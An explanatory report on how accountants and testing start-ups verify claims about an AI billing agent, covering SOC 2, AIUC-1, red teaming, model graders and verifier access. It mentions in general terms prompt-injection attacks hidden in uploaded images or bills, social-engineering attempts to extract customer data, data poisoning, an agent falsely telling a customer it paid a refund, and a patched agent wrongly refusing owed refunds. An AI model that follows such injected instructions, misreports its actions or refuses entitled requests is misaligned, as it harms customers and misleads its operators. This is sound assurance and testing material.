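In an attestation engagement, US accountants must ask the other party for a written assertion, according to O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements*. For claim (d), the assertion might read: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2026, we released no change to the agent until a release manager had approved it and recorded the approval." This is more precise than the brochure because it gives dates and identifies who had to approve changes.

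The vendor's managers also sign a written representation confirming that they have given the firm all the relevant information they know of. The signature is weak evidence on its own, since a dishonest manager would sign too. But if the managers refuse to sign, the firm has to reconsider their integrity and how far it can trust everything else they have told it.

The next step is to set the criteria, and for an AI product the word in claim (d) that is hard to define is "changes". A new software release counts, but the agent's answers can also change when an employee edits the prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), when someone replaces the tariff document that the agent consults, or when another company that supplies the underlying language model updates it. If the criteria cover only software releases, the vendor could comply fully even if the agent behaved differently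 every week.

ISAE 3000 requires complete criteria, which should prevent this, but only if someone on the team knows that editing a prompt can matter as much as changing the code. If the firm discovers halfway through that the criteria are unsuitable, it has to consider withdrawing. If it continues, it can't give the vendor a clean conclusion.

### Gathering the evidence

The firm should use the release system to list everything that went live, then look for an earlier approval of each item. Sampling the approval log instead would miss any release that nobody approved, because the log contains only approvals.

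The number of items the firm checks affects its chance of finding a problem. If the vendor released 120 changes in the six months and six of them had no approval, a random sample of 25 changes would miss all six about 24% of the time. For this claim, the firm can check all 120 with a short program, since the lists of changes and approvals are both digital.

A program can't tell whether the approvals reflect a real review, though. If the release manager approved a large change nine seconds after receiving it, the log entry is genuine but nobody can have reviewed the change. The firm also needs to know who can edit the log, because the whole log is unreliable if an engineer can add last month's approvals today. The firm might also try to release an unapproved change in a copy of the system to see whether the software blocks it.

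ISAE 3000 leaves most of these choices to the accountant's judgement but sets some minimum requirements. For reasonable assurance, the firm must understand the vendor's relevant controls, evaluate their design and confirm that they are in place. It can't do this just by asking the staff responsible. It must also weigh evidence both for and against the vendor's statement. If two sources are inconsistent, for instance because the log has 118 entries and the release system has 120, the firm must do more work to find out why.

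The firm then decides whether the exceptions are material, meaning roughly whether they could affect the decisions of people who use the report. Perhaps one of the 120 releases was an overnight emergency fix that the manager didn't approve until the next day. Claim (d) contains the word "only", so strictly speaking this one release makes it false. But an accountant gives a conclusion "in all material respects", and might reasonably give a clean one despite a single well-explained exception. The supplier therefore can't assume from a clean conclusion that there were no exceptions.

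### Three kinds of report

Accountants can report on the approvals in three ways, and readers can tell from the wording how much work is behind the report. CAMICO, which insures US accounting firms, lists the American versions as examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. The wording in the table is made up for claim (d) but follows the forms the standards allow.

| Kind of engagement | US name | What the firm does | What it could write |
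|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | Enough work to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level | "In our opinion, the vendor's statement is fairly stated in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Review | Less work, often with more questions to staff and fewer tests | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the vendor's statement is materially misstated." |
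| Agreed-upon procedures | Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps that the parties have chosen | "We compared 25 releases with the log. We found earlier approvals for 24 and none for the release of 14 May." |

The double negative in the second row is deliberate. It means that the accountant's work turned up no serious problem, which is weaker than saying that there isn't one. The IAASB requires firms to state in a limited assurance report that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in reasonable assurance. Even so, a firm that comes across a sign of a material misstatement must investigate until it can settle the matter.

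An agreed-upon procedures report contains findings but no opinion. The IAASB doesn't count this work as assurance, although US standards include it in attestation. *AT Section 201*, an older rule from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company audits, makes the parties who specify the procedures responsible for whether those procedures are sufficient. Only those parties may use the report. The AICPA now has a newer rule.

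This format may suit claim (a) better than the other two. The vendor and the supplier could agree on 1,000 billing questions, an answer key and the version to test, and the firm could report that 950 answers matched the key. The supplier would then have a number and know how it was produced. An opinion that the claim is "fairly stated in all material respects" would not tell the supplier how many wrong answers the accountant considered immaterial.

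If the firm finds something seriously wrong, it has to modify its conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the firm says the statement holds "except for" a particular problem, such as two weeks in April when approvals stopped. In an adverse conclusion, it says the statement as a whole is materially wrong. If the firm can't get enough evidence, it may have to disclaim a conclusion, which means it doesn't give one. A supplier that checks only that the report is signed could mistake any of these for a pass.

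### Who may rely on the report

The firm writes its report for the users it has identified, in this case the electricity supplier. The report has to name the criteria, summarise the work and, if the criteria were designed for a special purpose, warn readers that the information may not suit another purpose. A bank considering the same agent for loan enquiries should take that warning seriously, since the vendor may have left the loan features out of the approval process.

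The firm also has no duty to carry out further procedures after the date of its report. If the vendor abandons its approval process the following week, the report is just as correct about the first half of the year but much less useful to someone buying the agent in November.

### SOC 2

Software vendors usually deal with this by buying the same standard examination every year. The best known is SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls under the AICPA's attestation standards. A control is any step a company takes to prevent or catch a problem, such as requiring an approval before each release. The accountant evaluates the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses which of the other categories to add.

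Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A Type 1 report applies to a single date, and a Type 2 report applies to a period, often six or twelve months.

The difference between Type 1 and Type 2 reports is considerable for claim (d). Suppose the vendor's release system requires an approval, but an engineer turned this requirement off during a busy spell in March and back on in April. An accountant preparing a Type 1 report as of 30 June would find a well-designed control, while one preparing a Type 2 report for January to June would have a good chance of finding the March releases. The supplier should ask for a Type 2 report and check how long ago the period it covers ended.

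SOC 2 already covers approvals in some detail. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes revisions from October 2022 that emphasize keeping people from approving or testing their own changes. A vendor with a clean Type 2 report covering the agent has good evidence for claim (d), at least for the kinds of change its controls cover.

Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports with customers and serious prospects under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that wants a report for the general public can order a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that leaves out the detailed tests and results. The electricity supplier can therefore learn which controls the accountant tested and which of them failed, while its customers would see at most the SOC 3 report.

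The quality of SOC reports also varies. The *Journal of Accountancy* has reported accountants' warnings that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the credibility of the whole SOC reporting system, because firms that sell them in high volume may sacrifice quality and objectivity.

### A clean report and wrong answers

Suppose that in May the vendor replaces the agent's language model with a cheaper one and calls the result version 4.3. One engineer prepares the change and another checks that it runs. The release manager approves it at 10:14, and the log records the approval. Version 4.3 goes live at 11:00 and misreads the daily standing charge on bills as a monthly one. The share of billing questions it answers correctly falls from 95% to 80%.

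The accountant examines this release for a Type 2 report and correctly finds no exception, because the vendor approved the change before releasing it, a different person tested it, and the log is accurate. Claim (d) is true, but claim (a) is now badly false.

Conversely, a vendor whose engineers release improvements without telling anyone might have an excellent agent and still receive a qualified report. The supplier would then have reason to worry about future versions, but not to conclude that the agent's current answers were wrong.

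Adding the processing integrity category would help a little, since it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. The accountant would still examine the vendor's controls rather than mark the agent's answers, so the outcome would depend largely on what those controls are. If the vendor required each version to answer at least 964 of 1,000 fresh billing questions correctly before release, the accountant could check that somebody ran the test each time and that the version passed. Version 4.3 would have failed this test. A SOC 2 report would then provide indirect evidence about accuracy, though the supplier would still need to ask who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

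### AI in the revised criteria

In August 2026, SOC 2 still had no criteria specific to AI. An accountant could examine a company that sells an AI billing agent against the same criteria as one that stores payroll records, and none of those criteria mentioned prompts or training data.

The AICPA has since proposed a revision that, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reorganises the Trust Services Criteria and adds "points of focus" on AI. Points of focus are considerations listed under a criterion to help people decide whether a company meets it. The new ones cover AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. They also cover attacks by prompt manipulation, in which someone words a request to make the model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone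 corrupts the data the model learns from.

The points on prompt manipulation and model monitoring look the most useful for the billing agent. Prompt manipulation is relevant to claim (b) because an attacker might try to manipulate the agent into revealing another customer's record. With model monitoring, the vendor might notice within days that version 4.3 was getting standing charges wrong.

The timetable limits how much buyers should expect from the new criteria. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and if it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Vendors may adopt them earlier, but anyone shopping for an agent in 2027 will probably see many reports based on the old criteria.

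Points of focus are also not requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, an accounting firm's explanation of the AICPA's existing guidance, notes that a company's controls don't have to address every one. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. If that approach carries over, a vendor could have no control against data poisoning and still get a clean report, and the supplier would have to read the list of controls to find out.

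In November 2026 the AICPA opened a second consultation, on the criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Buyers can use the description to see what the accountant examined. For example, a vendor's SOC 2 report may cover the platform that stores its customers' data but not its recently launched chat agent.

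The attestation standards that SOC 2 is based on are changing more slowly. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives a proposed starting date of 15 June 2029 for revisions that mainly cover sustainability reports but also replace some of the general rules.

### What the four largest firms offer

The Big Four firms each sell both assurance and consulting, so a buyer who sees one of their names beside an AI product needs to know which the vendor paid for. In a consulting engagement, the firm and its client decide what work to do, and the IAASB notes that the work is generally for the client's benefit alone. Even excellent consulting work might not produce a conclusion that an outsider could rely on.

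PwC has distinguished most clearly between assurance and advisory work on AI. On 22 July 2025, PwC UK (2025) announced "Assurance for AI", which includes formal independent assurance over a company's controls around its AI systems, under professional standards such as the IAASB's. PwC described this as new and separate from its existing advisory services, in which it assesses governance and tests AI systems for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness.

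The billing agent's vendor could get a formal assurance report from PwC on the approval controls behind claim (d). Measuring how often the agent answers correctly, or whether it treats language groups equally, would come under testing and validation, which PwC lists with its advisory services. The formal service therefore covers the approvals, although the electricity supplier probably cares more about the answers.

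Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was some way from "unequivocally giving assurance of an AI model" (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). He warned that firms could face large liabilities if a product they had assured did not work as expected. He also pointed out that models develop over time and don't always react the same way to the same situation, and he thought that none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance of one.

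A firm that vouches for the accuracy of the agent's answers could face claims far larger than its fee. Suppose it charges £60,000 to examine the agent and concludes that the answers are accurate, but the agent then gives 200,000 households wrong advice that costs them £20 each, or £4 million in all. Whether anyone could recover that money from the firm would depend on the law and the terms of the engagement, but its partners would want to avoid such a claim. An opinion on whether managers logged their approvals carries much less of this risk.

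Morgan's point about changing models is a good argument against open-ended assurance, but a weaker one against an opinion on one named version during one past month, since the vendor can keep that version unchanged and the firm can ask it the same question several times to see how much the answers vary. PwC launched its service seven weeks after the article appeared, but it offered formal assurance over the controls, while Morgan was talking about the model, so the launch hardly refutes him.

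Deloitte was also preparing an AI assurance service in June 2025, Kissin reported. Richard Tedder, an audit partner there, called such assurance "critical" to AI adoption and expected demand from companies and from individuals who use AI to manage their health or finances. KPMG was not among the three firms that described such plans to the newspaper. Its US firm has approached AI through existing SOC examinations. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* announces a training webcast for people who prepare or commission SOC reports, rather than a separate assurance service for AI. It lists questions for accountants to consider, including when a company's use of AI is relevant to the examination and whether the engagement team has the right skills.

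The firms have commercial reasons to hurry. Kissin compares AI assurance to the market for checking companies' environmental and social reports, which gave auditors a new source of income. ICAEW held its first conference on AI assurance in May 2025, as the big accounting firms were trying to shape the field rather than lose it to start-ups.

### Are accountants the right people?

The accounting bodies, including ICAEW, ACCA, the AICPA and CPA Canada, want their members to have a large role in this work. The best argument for this is probably that accountants must follow rules on responsibility and record-keeping, whereas even a brilliant tester may send the vendor a score and delete the transcripts. Under ISAE 3000, the engagement partner takes responsibility for the quality of the work. The firm must keep a file that would let an experienced accountant with no connection to the job understand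 what the team did and why it reached its conclusion. If the team found evidence against its conclusion on an important matter, the file must show how the team dealt with it.

However, this is more an argument for the rules than for accountants. The IAASB allows other competent practitioners to use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical and quality control requirements at least as demanding as the profession's own. They must identify those requirements in their report. A testing start-up could in principle use the standard, but it would have to build the kind of internal checks that a large accounting firm already has.

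The usual objection to accountants is that they don't understand the technology well enough. The IAASB's text gives this some support, since it requires the engagement partner to know enough about the subject matter to accept responsibility for the conclusion. A partner who has examined software companies for years very likely knows enough for claim (d). For claim (b), the partner would need to judge whether a team of attackers had seriously tried to extract other customers' data, and few accountants learn to do that in their training.

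The accounting profession says that firms can hire or borrow the expertise they need. PwC says its teams combine specialists in machine learning and language technology with people from audit and risk management. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. ISAE 3000 also lets a firm use outside experts. The firm must check that an expert is competent and objective, learn enough about the expert's field, agree on the scope of the work and evaluate the result. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's provisions on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

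Hiring experts solves most of the problem, but the partner still has to know what to ask them. Suppose a red team reports that it spent ten days trying to make the agent leak data and failed. If the testers only typed questions into the chat window, they missed attacks that hide instructions in a photograph of a meter or in an uploaded bill. A partner who has never heard of such attacks won't ask about them, and may accept the testing as thorough. The firm can't blame the red team afterwards, because the IAASB doesn't let a firm's report imply that an expert's involvement reduces the firm's responsibility.

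## How do testing start-ups examine an AI system, and what access do they need?

A testing start-up gives the billing agent work to do and examines the results, whereas an accountant checking the agent mostly reads records of what the vendor's staff did. The start-up can catch faults that don't appear in those records, such as version 4.3's mistake with standing charges. For its tests, it asks for material that vendors guard more closely than an approval log, including the agent's standing instructions and sometimes the model itself.

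### Monitoring, testing and red teaming

Monitoring software connects to the live agent and checks conversations as they happen or soon afterwards. It could compare every account number in the agent's replies with the logged-in customer's account and alert someone when they differ. It could also track how many customers the agent hands over to human staff, since a sudden jump may mean that an update has gone wrong. Unlike prepared tests, monitoring covers real customers, but it detects a leak only after it has happened.

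If a vendor installs a start-up's monitoring software, sets the thresholds and decides how to respond to each alert, the vendor is checking itself and the evidence is first-party, even if the vendor advertises the arrangement as "independent monitoring". The start-up acts as a third-party verifier only if its own staff judge the results and report a conclusion to someone who relies on it.

Performance and bias tests produce the percentages and ratios for claims (a) and (c), about accuracy and equal treatment. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), red teaming typically combines a library of automated attacks with human testers, who manipulate an agent through a series of steps that a script wouldn't follow. For example, a tester might spend ten minutes posing as an elderly customer's carer before asking for that customer's balance.

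A red team's success rate doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the testers choose attacks they hope will work. If they extract data in 12 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean 12% of ordinary conversations leak data, though buyers sometimes read the results as if they came from a performance test.

### One test, from scope to report

Suppose the vendor wants to show that its agent pays only the refunds that the electricity supplier's rules allow. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that certifies AI agents, outlines a similar case in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*. AIUC sent these comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The numbers below are invented.

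The start-up first writes down what it will test: version 4.4 of the agent, with its prompt, refund rules, tariff documents, payment tool and spending limits. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying language model alone can't establish whether the agent built on it is under control. A model that might be harmless when the agent's payment tool rejects anything above £20 could make expensive mistakes without that limit.

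Next, the start-up defines failure. An agent that pays £35 has failed. An agent also fails if it tells a customer "I've refunded you £35" but pays nothing, which misleads the customer although the supplier loses no money, or if it refuses £12 to someone who is owed it. The start-up should count these failures separately and agree on a limit for each before the test, because an agent that never paid anyone would pass a test that counted only overpayments.

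The start-up then builds 400 cases: 200 ordinary requests adapted from real ones, 100 borderline requests and 100 attacks. For each case, someone who knows the refund rules writes down the right decision in advance. This can be the slowest part of the job. For example, if a customer was overcharged £14 on one bill and £9 on the next, it may be unclear whether that counts as one refund of £23, which is over the limit, or two refunds within it. If two of the supplier's managers disagree, the start-up has found a fault in the rules, and the supplier has to settle it before anyone can grade the agent.

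The start-up runs the cases on a copy of the live system with made-up customers and a dummy bank account. It runs each case five times, for a total of 2,000 conversations, because the agent may not make the same decision each time. A second language model plays the customer and answers any questions the agent asks. Simulated customers are cheap, but they may be more patient and spell better than real ones, so someone should read a sample of the conversations.

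The start-up records what the agent does as well as what it writes. AIUC recommends recording inputs and outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. It advises against relying on a model's written-out reasoning, which may not match the steps the model took. If the agent writes "The limit is £20, so I will decline" but the payment tool shows a transfer of £35, the tester should conclude that the agent made the transfer.

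An ordinary program can grade the payments by comparing each amount with the decision written down in advance. The agent's explanations to customers have to be read, and at two minutes each, 2,000 of them would take a person about 67 hours. The start-up therefore gives the job to another language model, along with the right answers and marking instructions.

### Checking a grader that is itself a model

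The grading model passes 1,900 of the 2,000 explanations, or 95%. To check that figure, the start-up picks 400 of the explanations at random and has human experts mark them without seeing the model's marks.

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say correct | 358 | 2 | 360 |
| Experts say wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

The model's grades match the experts' on 376 of the 400 explanations, or 94%. A grader that passed everything without reading it would still match the experts 90% of the time, because 90% of the explanations are correct. The number of wrong explanations the model caught, in the second row, is more useful. It caught only 18 of 40, which is why it reported 95% of the explanations as correct when the experts' figure is 90%.

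Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to allow for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.86, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.57. A start-up that reports only "94% agreement with human experts" is giving the more favourable figure.

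The start-up can also use the experts' marks to correct later scores. Let s be the share of correct explanations that the model passes (358/360) and f the share of wrong ones that it passes (22/40). If the model passes a share q of all explanations, the estimated true share is (q − f)/(s − f). If the next version's pass rate is 97.5%, the corrected estimate is about 96%. This works only if the model misses the same proportion of errors as before. A new version may make new kinds of mistake, and f is estimated from only 40 wrong explanations, so the experts should mark a fresh sample each time.

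Other checks take little work. The start-up can plant 50 explanations it knows are wrong and count how many the grader catches. It can also have two experts mark the same explanations independently to see how often they agree, since the grader is unlikely to agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. Where possible, it should use different models as agent and grader, because a model that misreads the standing charge when answering may misread it again when marking.

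### The report and the retest

AIUC says the report on such a test should record the pass criteria, the findings, the fixes and their retest, the remaining risk and any conditions for using the agent. The organisation that will use the agent, in this case the electricity supplier, then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and neither the start-up nor the vendor can decide for it.

In the first round, 12 of the 100 attacks produce an unauthorised refund at least once in five runs. The vendor adds a strongly worded paragraph to the agent's prompt. When the start-up repeats the 12 attacks, none of them works. If the start-up stopped testing there, its report would make the agent look secure.

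A careful tester would also write new attacks, in case the vendor has only blocked the wording of the old ones, and would repeat the ordinary requests. For example, 5 of 100 new attacks might still succeed, and the agent might now refuse 15 of the 120 customers who are owed a refund in the ordinary cases, compared with 3 before. The vendor would then have made the agent only somewhat safer, and more likely to refuse refunds in general. A fixed limit in the payment tool would probably have worked better, because a customer's message can't change it.

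### AIUC-1

AIUC sells certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, which combines recurring tests of this kind with an audit of the vendor's controls. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard. Certificate holders include Fieldguide, which makes audit software, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. KPMG was the first Big Four firm to have an AI product certified.

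The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of them ask the vendor to have some safeguard, policy or record. Six call for outside testing at least every three months, covering:

- attacks on the agent, including instructions smuggled into its input
- harmful outputs, such as offensive or biased replies and risky advice
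- replies outside the agent's job, such as medical advice from a billing agent
- further risks that the vendor has identified for its own product
- hallucinations, meaning invented or false information
- calls to tools, such as unauthorised payments

Under each requirement, the standard lists measures that a vendor "should" take, such as capping what the agent can pay out, and others that it "may" take, such as requiring human approval for sensitive payments. Some whole requirements are optional too, including the one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review. A supplier therefore can't assume that every certified agent has the same safeguards.

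The standard matches the vendor's five claims unevenly.

| Claim | What AIUC-1 asks for | What a certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 95% of answers correct | Safeguards against hallucination, with outside tests each quarter | The requirements set no minimum share of correct answers |
| (b) No leaks | Limits on the agent's access to data, filters for personal data, attack tests | Whether a leak is possible |
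| (c) Language groups treated equally | Outside tests for harmful outputs, which include bias | Refund rates by group; bias detection is a "may" |
| (d) Changes approved and logged | A list of changes that need approval, a named approver and records | Whether approved changes are good ones |
| (e) Fewer complaints | Nothing | The whole claim |

The requirement behind claim (d) suits AI better than a general rule about software releases does. AIUC says approval should be needed for changes of model, material changes to the prompt, the addition or removal of safeguards, and other changes that move test performance by about 10%. Without this list, an accountant would have to settle with the vendor what counts as a "change". Version 4.3 would have needed approval on at least two of these grounds.

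### Who audits, who tests and who authorises the auditors

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first chooses an agent for examination, and AIUC's staff help the vendor find and fill gaps in its safeguards. AIUC then tests the agent, and an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC authorised, says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice.

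Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor must review the live product's code, settings and logs. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of policies, processes and controls. One organisation has therefore checked a certified vendor's controls, while another has attacked its agent and also helped the vendor prepare.

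AIUC itself accredits AIUC-1 auditors. By contrast, three national bodies (American, Dutch and British) accredit BSI to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and none of them wrote that standard. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside check, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so its standing depends on AIUC's authority.

The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the joint offering that the AICPA and AIUC launched in October 2026 as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. The pairing is sensible because a test for false answers would have had a good chance of catching the error in version 4.3 that the SOC 2 examination missed.

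### Thousands of attacks, four times a year

Fieldguide (2026) describes the tests for its own certificate as thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. Mindgard puts the library at more than 5,000 scenarios but explains that many are variations on the same attacks. For example, a tester can type a hidden instruction into the chat, place it in a document the agent reads, or translate it into another language. Mindgard sells red-teaming software and has an interest in telling vendors they need more of it, but it is right that the size of the library matters less than whether the attacks suit the agent. The electricity supplier would learn almost nothing about how its agent handles refunds from a thousand attacks on an agent that writes code.

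A certificate is valid for 12 months, with tests each quarter to keep it. Quarterly testing is much better than an annual report for a product that may change every week, but the gaps are still long. If AIUC tested the billing agent in early April and the vendor switched models in May, the agent might misread standing charges for two months before the next test in July, unless the vendor caught the fault in its own testing before release.

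Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. According to Mindgard, AIUC had published no procedure or grace period for vendors that fail a quarterly test by mid-2026. A buyer could require in the contract that the vendor report a failed test within a few days.

The vendor also decides what the certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can choose which agent, tools and data AIUC and the auditor examine. A certificate might cover an agent's chat version but not its telephone version, which can also pay refunds. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million voice agents for customer support, sales and other work. No quarterly test could cover how every customer has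 set up its agents.

AIUC conceded to the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety. It also warned that if many organisations rely on a few assurance providers or testing methods, the same blind spot could give all of them false confidence at once, a risk that applies equally to reliance on AIUC.

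### Insurance tied to the certificate

ElevenLabs bought the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Mindgard explains that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs the policies and sets the prices, while a licensed company carries the risk and pays the claims. Press reports have named Beazley as one such partner. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums and may receive more when claims are low.

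AIUC's founders argue that their testing is more trustworthy because losses on certified agents would hurt the company. The argument has some merit, since an ordinary tester gets paid whether or not the agent later fails. In Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's representative discuss how insurance through Lloyd's of London changes the incentives in the audit market.

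Zeltser is more doubtful, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He thinks the closest precedent is the credit rating industry, where companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis.

How much AIUC would lose depends on the terms of its commission. In an invented example, AIUC keeps 20% of a £50,000 premium. If the certified agent causes £2 million of insured losses, the insurer pays the £2 million, while AIUC loses perhaps a bonus and some future business. The insurer would presumably end the arrangement if this kept happening, so AIUC has a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than if it paid the claims itself.

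Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to look only for harms likely to lead to large claims. A leak of 100,000 customer records might lead to one, but customers wrongly refused £3 refunds would rarely do so. And an insurer can cover a risky agent at a profit by charging more, so a policy doesn't prove that the agent works. The supplier should ask whose losses the policy covers, up to what amount, and whether it covers losses caused by wrong answers.

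### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested how specialist start-ups handle products already in use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot in February 2025 and released the results on 29 May. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications spanned ten industries. More than 100 people took part, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

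Under the rules set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles other media. It also had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out demonstrations. The work had to be technical testing rather than a check on procedures. The testers had to examine the whole application and could not belong to the organisation that had built or deployed it.

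The foundation insisted on testing whole applications for two reasons. First, the seriousness of an error depends on the setting, so a clinic should tolerate far fewer made-up answers than an internal helpdesk. Second, an application connects a model to other data and software, any of which can fail. The billing agent's model might read tariffs perfectly and still quote the wrong price because its search tool gave it last year's document, an error that a test of the model alone would miss.

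The organisers said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Shameek Kundu, the foundation's executive director, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The need for experts limits how far testing can be automated and how cheap it can become. In the invented refund test, too, the grading model looked reliable until experts marked the same explanations.

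Buyers can't use the pilot to estimate how often such applications fail. Each pair tested a different product in a different setting, so it would make little sense to combine the results or rank the 17 applications. The companies had also agreed to outside testing, and may have been more careful than most. The pilot does show that independent testers can test live applications within a few months, at least when the deployer cooperates.

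Afterwards, IMDA drafted a starter kit of voluntary testing guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. These are relevant to claims (a) and (b) about the billing agent, which concern accuracy and leaks. Undesirable content might include an insulting reply to a Polish customer, but detecting a lower refund rate for Polish speakers would need a separate test.

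The pilot's successor, a global AI assurance sandbox, opened in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* describes it as a standing programme that connects deployers with specialist testers and in which companies test against shared benchmarks. Eleven principles guide the evaluations, and the organisers have mapped them to NIST and ISO frameworks. Shared benchmarks could make results easier to compare than they were in the pilot, if they account for differences between settings such as clinics and helpdesks.

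### From documents to training data

The testers in Singapore worked with willing deployers. Elsewhere, AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists the information that verifiers may need:

- the requirements that set the boundaries of what the system does
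- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs
- the algorithm that produced the model, and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training)
- how people oversee the system and manage changes to it
- documents on management and governance

Access ranges from a few relevant documents to the system's full inner workings ("white box" access). The table lists the levels in between and matches them to the vendor's claims.

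| Access | What it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | That the vendor has an approval rule, part of claim (d) | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Queries to the agent | Accuracy (a) and refund rates by language (c); one leak disproves (b) | Why the agent decided as it did, and often which version answered |
| Logs, settings and change history | Approvals (d); whether the agent can open another customer's record (b) | How the model itself turns a request into a decision |
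| Code and model parameters | A more thorough search for leaks (b) and for decisions that depend on language (c) | How real customers will use the agent |
| Training data | Whether the data included personal details (b) or the test questions (a) | How the finished agent behaves |

Claim (e) isn't in the table because the evidence for it is in the supplier's complaints records, so even full access to the vendor's files wouldn't show whether the claim is true.

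Testing start-ups can do much of their work just by sending queries to the system. A start-up with only a login can estimate an AI agent's accuracy as well as one with the source code, provided the login leads to the same version that customers use. However, it can't see whether the agent paid a refund or only promised one, and the vendor may recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. Access to logs and settings solves the first problem and helps with the second.

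Access to the parameters matters most for red teaming. A tester who can only send queries has to guess which wording might fool the model, while one who has the parameters can calculate which changes to a message affect the reply most. If a tester with the parameters also finds nothing, the supplier has a better reason to believe that an attacker would struggle. However, a large model has billions of parameters, and nobody can find the rule for refunds by reading them.

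Training data can reveal problems that other evidence doesn't show. For example, an outsider who saw Workado's training data could have predicted, without running any tests, that its AI detector would struggle with blog posts. Similarly, if the vendor's 1,000 billing questions appear in the training data, a score of 95% may partly reflect memorized answers.

Many vendors can't grant the deepest access because they rent their language model from a larger developer and have neither its parameters nor its training data. AIUC-1 requires these vendors to vet their supplier. For the gravest misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, it calls for the results of the model developer's own tests, so that part of the certificate relies on first-party evidence.

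### Secrets and sealed computers

Developers have several reasons to refuse access. The UK government found that firms prioritise delivering the product, don't realise what risks their systems pose, or worry about commercial confidentiality. For example, a rival with a billing agent's prompt and refund rules could copy months of work. Some firms also lack established ways to record and store information about their systems, so they couldn't easily give it to a verifier.

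The worry about security is also reasonable, because a good red-team report lists attacks that work, and anyone who steals it before the vendor has fixed the faults can use them. AIUC-1 therefore tells vendors to restrict access to their test records and limit the technical detail they publish. The supplier may have to accept a summary that gives the number and severity of the successful attacks but not their wording.

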